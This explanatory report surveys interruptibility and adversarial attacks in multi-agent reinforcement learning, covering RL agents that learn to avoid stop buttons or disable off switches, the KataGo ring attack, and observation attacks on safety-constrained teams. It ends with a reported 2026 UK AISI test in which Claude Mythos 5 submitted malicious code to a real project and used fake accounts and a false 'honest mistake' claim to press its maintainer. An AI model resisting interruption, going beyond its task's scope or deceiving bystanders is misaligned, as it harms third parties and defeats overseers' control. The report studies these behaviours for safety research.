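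A shield that enforces cooperation can also leave an agent open to exploitation. In the simplest Stag Hunt, with one choice per player and no grid, Chatterji and Acar's strictest shield forbids the safe option. If a human partner always takes the safe option, the shielded agent hunts alone and loses points every time. A hostile player could do this on purpose. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the weaknesses of safe team training methods, including MACPO.

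## Interrupting one agent while others are learning

A person who supervises several robots may need to stop one of them while the rest carry on. If the robots are still learning, the interruption becomes part of their experience, and they may learn to behave in ways that prevent further interruptions.

### One agent and a stop button

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it back in, and the robot earns nothing. If each shift consists of one job, going outside takes an extra step, and the discount factor is 0.9, then going outside is worth 0.9 without interruptions, and the robot should go. With interruptions, going outside is worth 0.45 on average, so a robot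 that learns from them stays indoors, even on dry days.

An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not change what it eventually learns to do. In the long run, it should learn the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy, so that it does not look like a feature of the warehouse. In state s, the agent chooses action a with probability

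θₜ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θₜ I(s)) π(a | s).

Here π is the agent's ordinary policy and π_INT is the policy it must follow when interrupted. I(s) is a rule built into the agent that rates, from 0 to 1, whether state s calls for an interruption, for example because someone has pressed the stop button. θₜ is the probability that the agent obeys such a call at step t. It starts below 1 because an agent that someone always stops at the door would never learn what is outside, and it rises towards 1 during training. One permitted schedule is θₜ = 1 − 1/log t, under which the agent still ignores about 7 per cent of calls at the millionth step, which is a drawback for an emergency stop.

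Whether an agent is safely interruptible then depends on its learning rule. Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate the total future reward of each action in each state. After an action that earns r and leads to state s′, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

which assumes that the agent will take the best available action next. For the warehouse robot, the best action outside is to carry a box, so going outside keeps its value of 0.9 however often it rains. A similar algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Half the time that action is a shutdown, so the estimate falls to 0.45. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by having it use an action drawn from its ordinary policy instead, even when a person has overridden that policy.

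*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tested these rules on a gridworld from DeepMind's safety suite, in which a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa with essentially the same repair left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa learned to disable it, and so did an evolution strategy, which searches directly for policies with high total reward. In a second gridworld, the agent could drink whisky that made its later movements erratic. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa ignored this effect and drank the whisky, while ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it. A learning rule that ignores interruptions can therefore also ignore damage, unless the designer represents the damage as part of the environment.

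### Two cars on a narrow road

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows why this solution fails when several agents learn. In its example, two self-driving cars travel along a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is very close, because he fears a collision. Bob never takes over.

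Suppose Bob's car is behind Adam's. It earns 10 points a minute at full speed and 4 when Adam brakes, and loses 2 for following too closely. Without interruptions, keeping a safe distance earns 10 and tailgating earns 8. If Adam brakes half the time when Bob's car leaves him room, keeping a safe distance earns only 7, so tailgating earns more. This is true whenever Adam brakes more than a third of the time. If it then snows and Adam needs to slow down, he can't do so safely because Bob's car is too close, even though his own controls work perfectly.

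Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm would not prevent this. Such an algorithm makes a car disregard its own interruptions, but nobody interrupts Bob's car. It observes only that the car in front slows down less often when followed closely.

The single-agent definition also stops making sense here, because it compares the agent's learned policy with an optimal one. The best policy for Bob's car depends on what Adam's car does, and many learning algorithms are not guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium in a Markov game.

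### Two conditions on learning

El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility, which concerns each learning step instead of the final policy. It has two conditions.

1. Exploration stays possible. There must be some schedule on which θₜ rises to 1 while the agents still try every joint action in every state infinitely often.
2. Updates do not depend on the interruption probability. Given the agents' current Q-values, the state and the action, the chance of any particular new Q-value must be the same whatever θₜ is.

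In symbols, the second condition for agent i is

P(Qₜ₊₁⁽ⁱ⁾ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θₜ) = P(Qₜ₊₁⁽ⁱ⁾ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ),

where Qₜ stands for the Q-values of all the agents.

Interruptions may still affect how often each situation comes up. If the agents could settle into more than one stable pattern of behaviour, frequent interruptions can push them towards a particular pattern. The definition rules out only patterns that could not have been stable without interruptions.

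The first condition can be met, but only slowly. Suppose each agent acts at random with probability ε = 1/log t, θₜ is 1 − 1/log t, and an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step. Around the millionth step, two agents with two actions each would try their least favoured joint action about once in 146,000 steps. Ten agents would practically never try theirs. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that this is the worst case and that real operators would interrupt less.

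They also give a second schedule, in which ε and 1 − θ shrink in inverse proportion to the m-th root of n, where m is the number of agents and n the number of visits to a state. This appears to be a mistake, because under constant interruption the chance of a rare joint action falls as 1/n², too fast for the agents to keep trying it forever. Using the 2m-th root would fix this, and for one agent it gives the square root that Orseau and Armstrong used.

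### Learners that see everyone's actions

A joint-action learner observes every agent's action and keeps a separate Q-value for each joint action. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such learners meet both conditions if they explore enough and use a neutral learning rule. A rule is neutral if, given the state, joint action and Q-values, neither the update nor the recorded experience depends on θ. Q-learning is neutral, but ordinary Sarsa is not.

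The proof relies on the reward and the next state depending on the agents' actions, regardless of who chose those actions. Bob's car would store a value of 10 for keeping its distance while Adam's car drives on, and a value of 4 for keeping its distance while Adam's car brakes. If Adam's car brakes more often, Bob's car gets more data about the second value, but neither value changes.

But the car still has to choose an action. If it predicts how often Adam will brake and averages the two entries, it gets 7 again and starts tailgating. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest extending the second condition to everything the policy depends on, including predictions about other agents. Like central shields, the tables become unmanageable for large teams.

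### Learners that see only their own

An independent learner keeps Q-values only for its own actions and treats everyone else as part of the environment. This is cheaper, and often works in practice, but it breaks the second condition even in a very simple game. In the paper's counterexample, agents a and b each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 point if their choices match. The operator's interruptions force a to choose 0 and b to choose 1. Suppose b currently prefers 1. When a chooses 0, it earns the point only if b escapes interruption and then picks 0 while exploring, which has probability

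(1 − θ) × ε/2.

The update to a's estimate therefore depends on θ, although Q-learning itself is neutral.

The same game describes two robots, A and B, that meet in a corridor and pass each other if both keep left or both keep right. Suppose B prefers left but explores 10 per cent of the time by choosing a side at random, so it keeps left in 95 per cent of meetings. A supervisor then starts steering B to the right in 60 per cent of meetings, perhaps because of a wet patch on the floor. B now keeps left in 0.4 × 0.95 = 38 per cent of meetings. If B's own preference stays the same for a while, A's estimates move towards the following values.

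| What A learns from | Value of keeping left | Value of keeping right |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| All meetings, with B interrupted in 60 per cent | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Only the meetings without an interruption | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, one interrupted meeting in which A keeps left lowers A's estimate for keeping left from 0.95 to 0.855. After enough such meetings, A switches to the right, even though nobody has interrupted A and the rewards haven't changed. If the supervisor stopped interrupting at that point, the robots would pass each other in about 10 per cent of meetings instead of 90 per cent until one of them relearned. A joint-action learner would avoid the shift because it would record 1 for both keeping left and 0 for a mismatch throughout.

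### Discarding interrupted experience

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose the remedy in the last row of the table. At the end of each step, every agent receives a signal indicating whether any agent was interrupted, and discards the step if so. They prove that independent learners with a neutral rule and enough exploration then satisfy both conditions. Bob's car would learn only from the minutes when Adam left the controls alone, and would find that keeping its distance earns 10.

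Discarding data can also introduce bias, as Orseau and Armstrong warned. The proof assumes that an interruption does not depend on the outcome, given the state and the joint action. Suppose a car skids on 10 of 100 icy bends, and the passenger grabs the wheel during 8 of the skids, within the same time step. Discarding those steps leaves 2 skids in 92 bends, so the car learns that the risk of skidding is about 2 per cent instead of 10.

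The amount of data left also shrinks quickly as the team grows. If people interrupt each agent independently in 10 per cent of steps, a team of ten keeps 35 per cent of its experience and a team of fifty keeps 0.5 per cent. The signal also has to come from everyone, which a developer can arrange within one fleet of robots. But a human driver in the next lane will not send a message each time they brake for an unusual reason.

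Bob's car has little experience of a car in front braking without warning, because it discarded every step in which Adam braked. If the interruptions continue after training, it would still need a separate safeguard, such as the following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

### Neural networks and recent work

El Mhamdi and colleagues ran no experiments, and their proofs cover agents that store Q-values in tables and observe the full state. Most agents now use neural networks, where an update for one situation also changes the estimates for others. The researchers suggest that a network might overfit the states that interruptions push the agents into, and that training more often on data from long uninterrupted periods could help. Many current methods, including the team algorithm MACPO, adjust the policy directly instead of learning Q-values. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether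 such methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

A limited literature search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that tests dynamic safe interruptibility with several learning agents. The closest experiment, in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026), had one learner, a simulated drone trained to fly past ten moving aircraft using a network with a memory of earlier observations. When a supervisor took control during training, the algorithm did not use those steps to reward or penalise the drone's proposed actions, which resembles discarding those steps. It did use them to train its estimates of future reward, so interruptions could still influence what the drone learned.

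The study compared matched pairs of flights, one with an override and one without. With a standard network, in 15 per cent of all pairs the drone crashed after regaining control in the interrupted flight but did not crash in the uninterrupted one. The network's memory, which kept updating during the override, was part of the cause. When the researchers copied the memory from an interrupted flight into an uninterrupted one, leaving the drone's position unchanged, collisions rose by 4.6 per cent. Erasing the memory when the drone regained control made the problem worse. Three new designs, which signalled to the network when someone had replaced its previous action, reduced the 15 per cent figure to between 4 and 6 per cent.

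In a small trial, one human operator interrupted forty flights with each design. With the standard network, only the uninterrupted flight succeeded in about 65 per cent of all pairs of interrupted and uninterrupted flights, compared with 21 to 25 per cent with the new designs. An agent may therefore need to know about an interruption to recover from it, even if it should not learn to avoid interruptions. The study measured recovery, so it does not show whether the drone had learned to seek or avoid overrides. The surrounding aircraft did not learn.

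Teams also need to cope when one member stops. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated combat team that regrouped after one agent stopped moving. Weaker members fell back while a healthier one held the front. This ability is useful if a person has to switch off one robot, but the test did not cover whether the others would learn to prevent the shutdown.

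Two studies use the terms "corrigibility" and "safely interruptible" for problems other than interrupting one agent while others learn. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, analyse when two agents would both choose to ask a person for guidance. In some cases an agent became more willing to ask as the person became less rational, which the researchers call counterintuitive. They assume that the person follows a fixed strategy, and leave learning to future work. Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, call a language model safely interruptible if it uses a partner's good suggestions and resists misleading ones. That is sensible for advice, but an emergency stop should work whether or not the agent agrees with it.

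Some developers want agents to learn from interruptions, because a person who presses the stop button is usually reporting a mistake. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) describe a simulated lander that a supervisor stopped whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground altogether instead of landing. Their method starts from an existing policy and penalises departures from it, which helped the lander complete the task. A designer who uses the same button for correction and for emergencies has to decide which presses the agent should learn from.

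Recent policy proposals focus on making sure the stop button works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for stop mechanisms that operate outside an agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) adds that stopping one agent must also stop any work it has delegated to others. Adam's car would meet the first requirement, since he could always take control, but Bob's car had still made it dangerous for him to brake.

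El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that their approach also protects against a malicious passenger, who overrides one car to teach the other car bad habits. The second condition keeps such a passenger from distorting individual updates. But the passenger still influences which situations the cars meet and, if they discard interrupted steps, which data they keep. A passenger who takes over before every icy bend could leave both cars with almost no experience of driving on ice.

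## Adversarial opponents: players who try to make the agent fail

A malicious passenger can distort what an agent learns, but another player can also defeat an agent that has finished learning. The player can do this with legal moves alone, without tampering with the agent's code or sensors, by creating situations that the agent never met in training and handles badly. A policy trained to defeat a particular agent this way is an adversarial policy, and the agent it attacks is the victim.

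If the victim no longer learns, the attacker faces a single-agent Markov decision process and can train an adversarial policy with ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues argue that a fixed victim is a realistic assumption, because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a policy and then freeze it. Freezing prevents new faults from appearing, but it also lets an attacker train against the exact policy in use.

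### Winning without standing up

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that an earlier team had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while another humanoid, the blocker, tries to stop it. The researchers trained a new blocker against the frozen runner for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the runner's training. The blocker received a reward only at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative otherwise.

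The new blocker never learned to stand up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's movements from the runner by showing it a fixed, typical starting position instead.

| | Normal blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner observes the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Runner does not observe the blocker | 78% | 1% |

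When the runner could not observe its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker but won almost every time against the adversarial one. The adversarial blocker had therefore won by adopting postures that made the runner's network choose bad movements, rather than by blocking its path. Information that helps an agent against ordinary opponents can also let an attacker influence it.

The method's success varied between games and victims. In a sumo game, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary could not lie down. It knelt in the centre of the ring instead, and one victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims it won 62 and 45 per cent of games, fewer than ordinary opponents won. The adversary did much worse in a version with four-legged robots. The researchers suggest that these robots' fewer joints gave the adversary less control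 over what the victim observed.

The victims had trained by self-play, which does not necessarily prepare an agent for every opponent. In a symmetric game, even a weak policy breaks even against an exact copy of itself. Suppose an agent plays rock 40 per cent of the time, and paper and scissors 30 per cent each. It breaks even against its copy, but an opponent that always plays paper gains 0.1 points per round. Self-play would soon correct this imbalance in such a small game, but in a large game training can stop while serious weaknesses remain.

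### The attack on KataGo

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Go players take turns placing stones, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than their opponent.

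KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then examines possible continuations. Search is measured in visits per move, and more visits make the program stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

The adversary trained by playing against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early versions and moving on to stronger ones with more search. It learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required running the network on chosen positions, but not access to its weights.

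The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. When the researchers prohibited KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Repeating the attack against this patched version revealed a different weakness. The second adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The second adversary also beat the unpatched program.

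| KataGo's search | Games | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits per move | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits per move | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits per move | 50 | 72% |

More search helped, but ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The last figure comes from 50 games, which are consistent with a true rate of roughly 58 to 84 per cent. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions tested from games it had lost.

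The adversary was a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public server. KataGo's results against strong players were therefore of little use for predicting how it would do against this weak one.

Another researcher, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and learned its strategy well enough to use it without a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, the strongest available on the server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost certainly beat anyone.

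### Defences that stopped only the last attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the updated program, even when the program used only 32 visits. After further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against the same network using 4,096 visits.

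Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. They wanted a program that would avoid blunders no human would make, take a lot of computation to attack, and overcome its weaknesses with more search.

The second defence consisted of nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. About 18 per cent of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play, to preserve its ordinary skill.

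For the third defence, the researchers changed the type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, so it might misjudge a large ring of stones. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They trained one from scratch by self-play and estimated that it reached the level of top human players.

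| Defended program | Its search per move | New or retrained adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo trained on more ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

All four losses involved variants of the ring attack. A human player would find them about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn each one separately. The original adversary, which had never played the vision transformer before, beat it in 2.5 per cent of games at a lower level of search. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which an agent plays only opponents that evaluate rings in the same mistaken way.

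The defences made attacks harder. When the December 2023 version used 65,536 visits, the adversary's win rate fell from 65 to 27 per cent, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. Another adversary, trained separately against the nine-round version, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. However, this adversary was trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defended program.

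Learning to resist a known attack took relatively little computation. In the nine-round defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. The difficulty for a defender is finding every attack that matters, since an attacker needs only one that works.

### Go in 2025 and 2026

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates do not apply to current versions. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues describe this network as more robust but still vulnerable. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis, still uses KataGo as an example of a strong agent that loses to a weak adversary. It also describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a policy fails, without the need to train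 an adversary.

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, with a two-stone advantage and KataGo limited to 20 seconds per move. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, although Pelrine had done so years earlier. According to the Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026), Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and protecting the lead from his two extra stones.

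The match tested KataGo against excellent ordinary play, so it provides little evidence about whether the ring attack still works. Shin needed a two-stone advantage, whereas Pelrine won despite giving his opponent nine stones. The programs and time limits differed, but the contrast suggests that exploiting a known weakness can help much more than general skill.

### Raising the safety cost without lowering the reward

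Go programs have no separate safety budget, so these results concern only winning and losing. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* examines teams trained under safety constraints with MACPO and three other algorithms. The attacker, which is not another player, makes small, bounded changes to what some of the agents observe, as a faulty or compromised sensor might. It has full access to the team's neural networks.

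In one task, six agents jointly control a simulated robot hand. The table compares the team's reward and safety cost per episode before and during an attack on three agents. The last column gives the safety cost when the disturbances were random.

| Training algorithm | Reward, before and during attack | Cost, before and during attack | Cost with random disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526.3 → 537.6 | 66.1 → 129.8 | 128.8 |
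| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 618.7 → 626.6 | 0.0 → 21.4 | 0.0 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 → 634.9 | 7.2 → 26.3 | 8.1 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 → 552.4 | 26.9 → 46.8 | 46.9 |

MACPO's cost almost doubled while its reward rose slightly. An operator who monitored only the reward would have noticed nothing wrong. This can happen because a safety constraint usually makes a policy give up some reward, and a disturbance that makes the policy less cautious can restore that reward.

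For MACPO and HASAC-Lag, random disturbances raised the cost about as much as the attack did, so these two policies were fragile even without an intelligent attacker. However, the random disturbances also reduced their rewards by 5 to 8 per cent, which an operator might have noticed. The other two policies tolerated random disturbances well but not the attack, so testing them with noise alone would have made them look safer than they were.

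The researchers also prove an upper limit on the extra cost, which grows with the square of the number of disturbed agents. The measured damage to MACPO grew much more slowly, by 40, 60 and 64 points for one, two and three agents. To detect such attacks, they suggest comparing the cost the team's networks predict with the actual cost.

### Why an average budget does not limit a chosen opponent

Let C(π, k) be the expected cost when an agent with policy π meets opponent k, and let pₖ be the share of training episodes with that opponent. A constraint on the average requires

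Σₖ pₖ C(π, k) ≤ d,

where d is the budget. Since costs cannot be negative, this implies only that

C(π, k) ≤ d / pₖ

for any particular opponent. Suppose the budget is 0.05 collisions per episode and one opponent appears in one training episode in a thousand. The limit for that opponent is 0.05 / 0.001 = 50 collisions per episode, which is useless if an episode ends at the first collision. For an opponent that never appeared in training, there is no limit at all. An attacker looks for exactly the opponents against which the cost is highest, and these may be very rare in training or absent from it.

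A worst-case constraint instead requires

maxₖ C(π, k) ≤ d,

for every opponent in a stated set. Between the two is a limit on the average over the worst few per cent of cases, like the tail risk that CARGO uses for merging cars. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) uses a measure of this kind to compare agents under attack.

In the doorway example, suppose 99 per cent of visitors cause 0.02 expected collisions per episode and 1 per cent deliberately cause one in every episode. The overall average is 0.03, so the robot passes a test that applies the budget of 0.05 to the average. It fails if the same budget applies to the worst 5 per cent of visitors, whose average is 0.22, or to the worst case, which is 1.00.

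### The price of preparing for the worst

If a hostile visitor steps into the doorway whenever the robot tries to pass, the robot must wait in 95 per cent of episodes to meet its budget. With the human visitors in the original example, it must wait in only 75 per cent. A robot prepared for the hostile visitor therefore tries to pass in 5 per cent of episodes instead of 25, even when no hostile visitor is there.

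Guarding against the worst case need not reduce performance as much in Go. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result against every opponent. Tseng and colleagues therefore see no fundamental conflict between playing well and being hard to exploit. But in driving, the players partly depend on each other's cooperation, and Gleave and colleagues note that even the best policy in such games may be exploitable.

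Training against attackers can still make an agent worse against ordinary opponents in a competitive game. Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against the adversarial blocker, whose win rate fell from 87 to about 10 per cent, but the runner lost its ability to deal with normal blockers. A runner trained against both kinds kept most of its ordinary skill, although the normal blocker won 57 per cent of games, roughly ten percentage points more than before. New adversaries then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original. They now won by tripping the runner, which suggests that retraining had removed the earlier confusion.

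Testing also takes more work, because each defence needs its own attackers. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* tested six defended agents against 432 versions of one attack that disturbs observations. The strongest 5 per cent of attackers differed greatly from one defence to another. A developer who reuses the attackers that beat an old agent may therefore greatly overestimate the safety of a new one.

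Random disturbances are an easier substitute for an adversary in training, but they may not prepare an agent for disturbances that an opponent chooses. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an attacker removed some of an agent's available actions in a small poker game, which reduced its average result to −2.45. Training with randomly missing actions improved this only to −1.82, and another method that used a fixed set of random restrictions resulted in −2.64.

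Some researchers seek guarantees instead. In a robust Markov game, the designer specifies a set of ways in which the environment might differ from the model, and the agents optimise their results for the worst of these. Many algorithms for this need an amount of data that grows with the number of joint actions, which soon becomes unmanageable. Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, avoid this growth for environments with a suitable linear structure. Leaving out minor factors, the data their algorithm needs is at most proportional to

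H⁹ m³ / ε⁴,

where H is the number of steps in an episode, m is the number of features that describe an agent's situation and action, and ε is the permitted error. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies this limit by 512, and halving the error multiplies it by 16. The algorithm may need less in practice, but its guarantee never extends to behaviour outside the set that the designer specified.

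### Most people are not optimised attackers

A developer could object that these precautions are excessive because ordinary people do not train neural networks to defeat a robot or a racing game, and some evidence supports this. In the sumo and blocking games, opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of the time, so unusual behaviour alone was not enough to defeat the victims. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited KataGo's weaknesses before their attack, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019.

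However, the same limp and random opponents won 30 to 50 per cent of games in a simulated penalty shoot-out, where the victim had to score past them. People can also find simple weaknesses without an algorithm, such as a racing agent's habit of always giving way when another car steers towards it.

The KataGo case also shows that once an algorithm has found an attack, people can use it without one. Pelrine learned the strategy from game records, and other people then used it against several Go programs. Online players found more ring positions that KataGo misjudged, and its developer added them to the training data. If thousands of robots or cars run the same policy, a method that works against one is likely to work against the rest.

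*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks by third parties that share the environment with the victim but are not its direct opponents. Retraining the victim did not solve the problem, because its defence collapsed when the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them.

The protection a robot needs depends partly on how many attackers it will meet. At the collision rates in the doorway example above, the average stays within the budget until about 3 per cent of visitors are hostile. A developer might reasonably expect a smaller share at first, but it could rise quickly if someone posts a video showing how to make the robot crash. A low average also does not protect the people whom a hostile visitor injures.

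## The July 2026 UK AI Security Institute test: real people inside a test environment

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive people who had no part in its task. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. One was Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5, working as an agent that ran commands on a computer. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

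The maintainer was a bystander, like the second person in Disempower-Grid, but Mythos 5 had to work out whether the maintainer was a real person or a character in the exercise.

### What happened during the test

The task was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times. It gave them open internet access so they could download tools. It switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous activity to measure the models' full abilities. It did not specifically tell the models to avoid using the internet or deceiving people.

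In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious run. Mythos 5 first tried to solve the challenge by permitted means and failed. It then concluded that the target system got software from GitHub, a public site where developers share and review code, and submitted code to a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. An outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add the malicious code again. It continued until it reached the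 limit on how much text it could process.

One agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts and files it had left behind. The runs were therefore not fully independent, and one agent's misconduct could make another's easier.

The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the test within about an hour. The maintainer never accepted the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It added that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the attempt from succeeding. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

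### Replaying the attack

On 23 October, UK AISI published its analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), and Anthropic published its own, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes how the team replayed the attack in simulation to find out whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it mistook the maintainer for a simulated character.

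When a task produces more text than a model can process at once, the system replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced the word "personas", which it used for real people, with neutral words. They also added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the scope of the exercise, that the agent was on the live internet, and that the attack would affect real people.

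The researchers used each edited summary in two ways. They had the model resume its task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access generated the responses to its commands. Separately, they asked the model directly whether attacking would harm a real person and whether the attack was in scope. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, or 225 per model.

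With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attempted or prepared a further attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. A result of 25 out of 25 is consistent with a true rate as low as about 86 per cent.

An explicit prohibition had much more effect. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs, though that is still a lot for a direct order. The model could therefore stop, but information about the maintainer had not been enough to make it do so. Järviniemi and colleagues note that operators would often put such an order in their own instructions instead of a summary, where it might carry more weight.

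Other models showed the same gap between answers and behaviour as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, the newer Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the models were asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

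The replays began when the attack was already under way, and the summary still listed the malicious code among the planned next steps. The replays therefore measure whether a model abandons an attack, which may be harder than not starting one. Consistent with this, XenoSpectrum reports that in the October analyses, recognising harm early reduced attacks, but the models almost never stopped once an attack had begun.

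### One hundred new challenges

To measure how often models start such attacks, the researchers created 100 simulated challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to reach a permitted target. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
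|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

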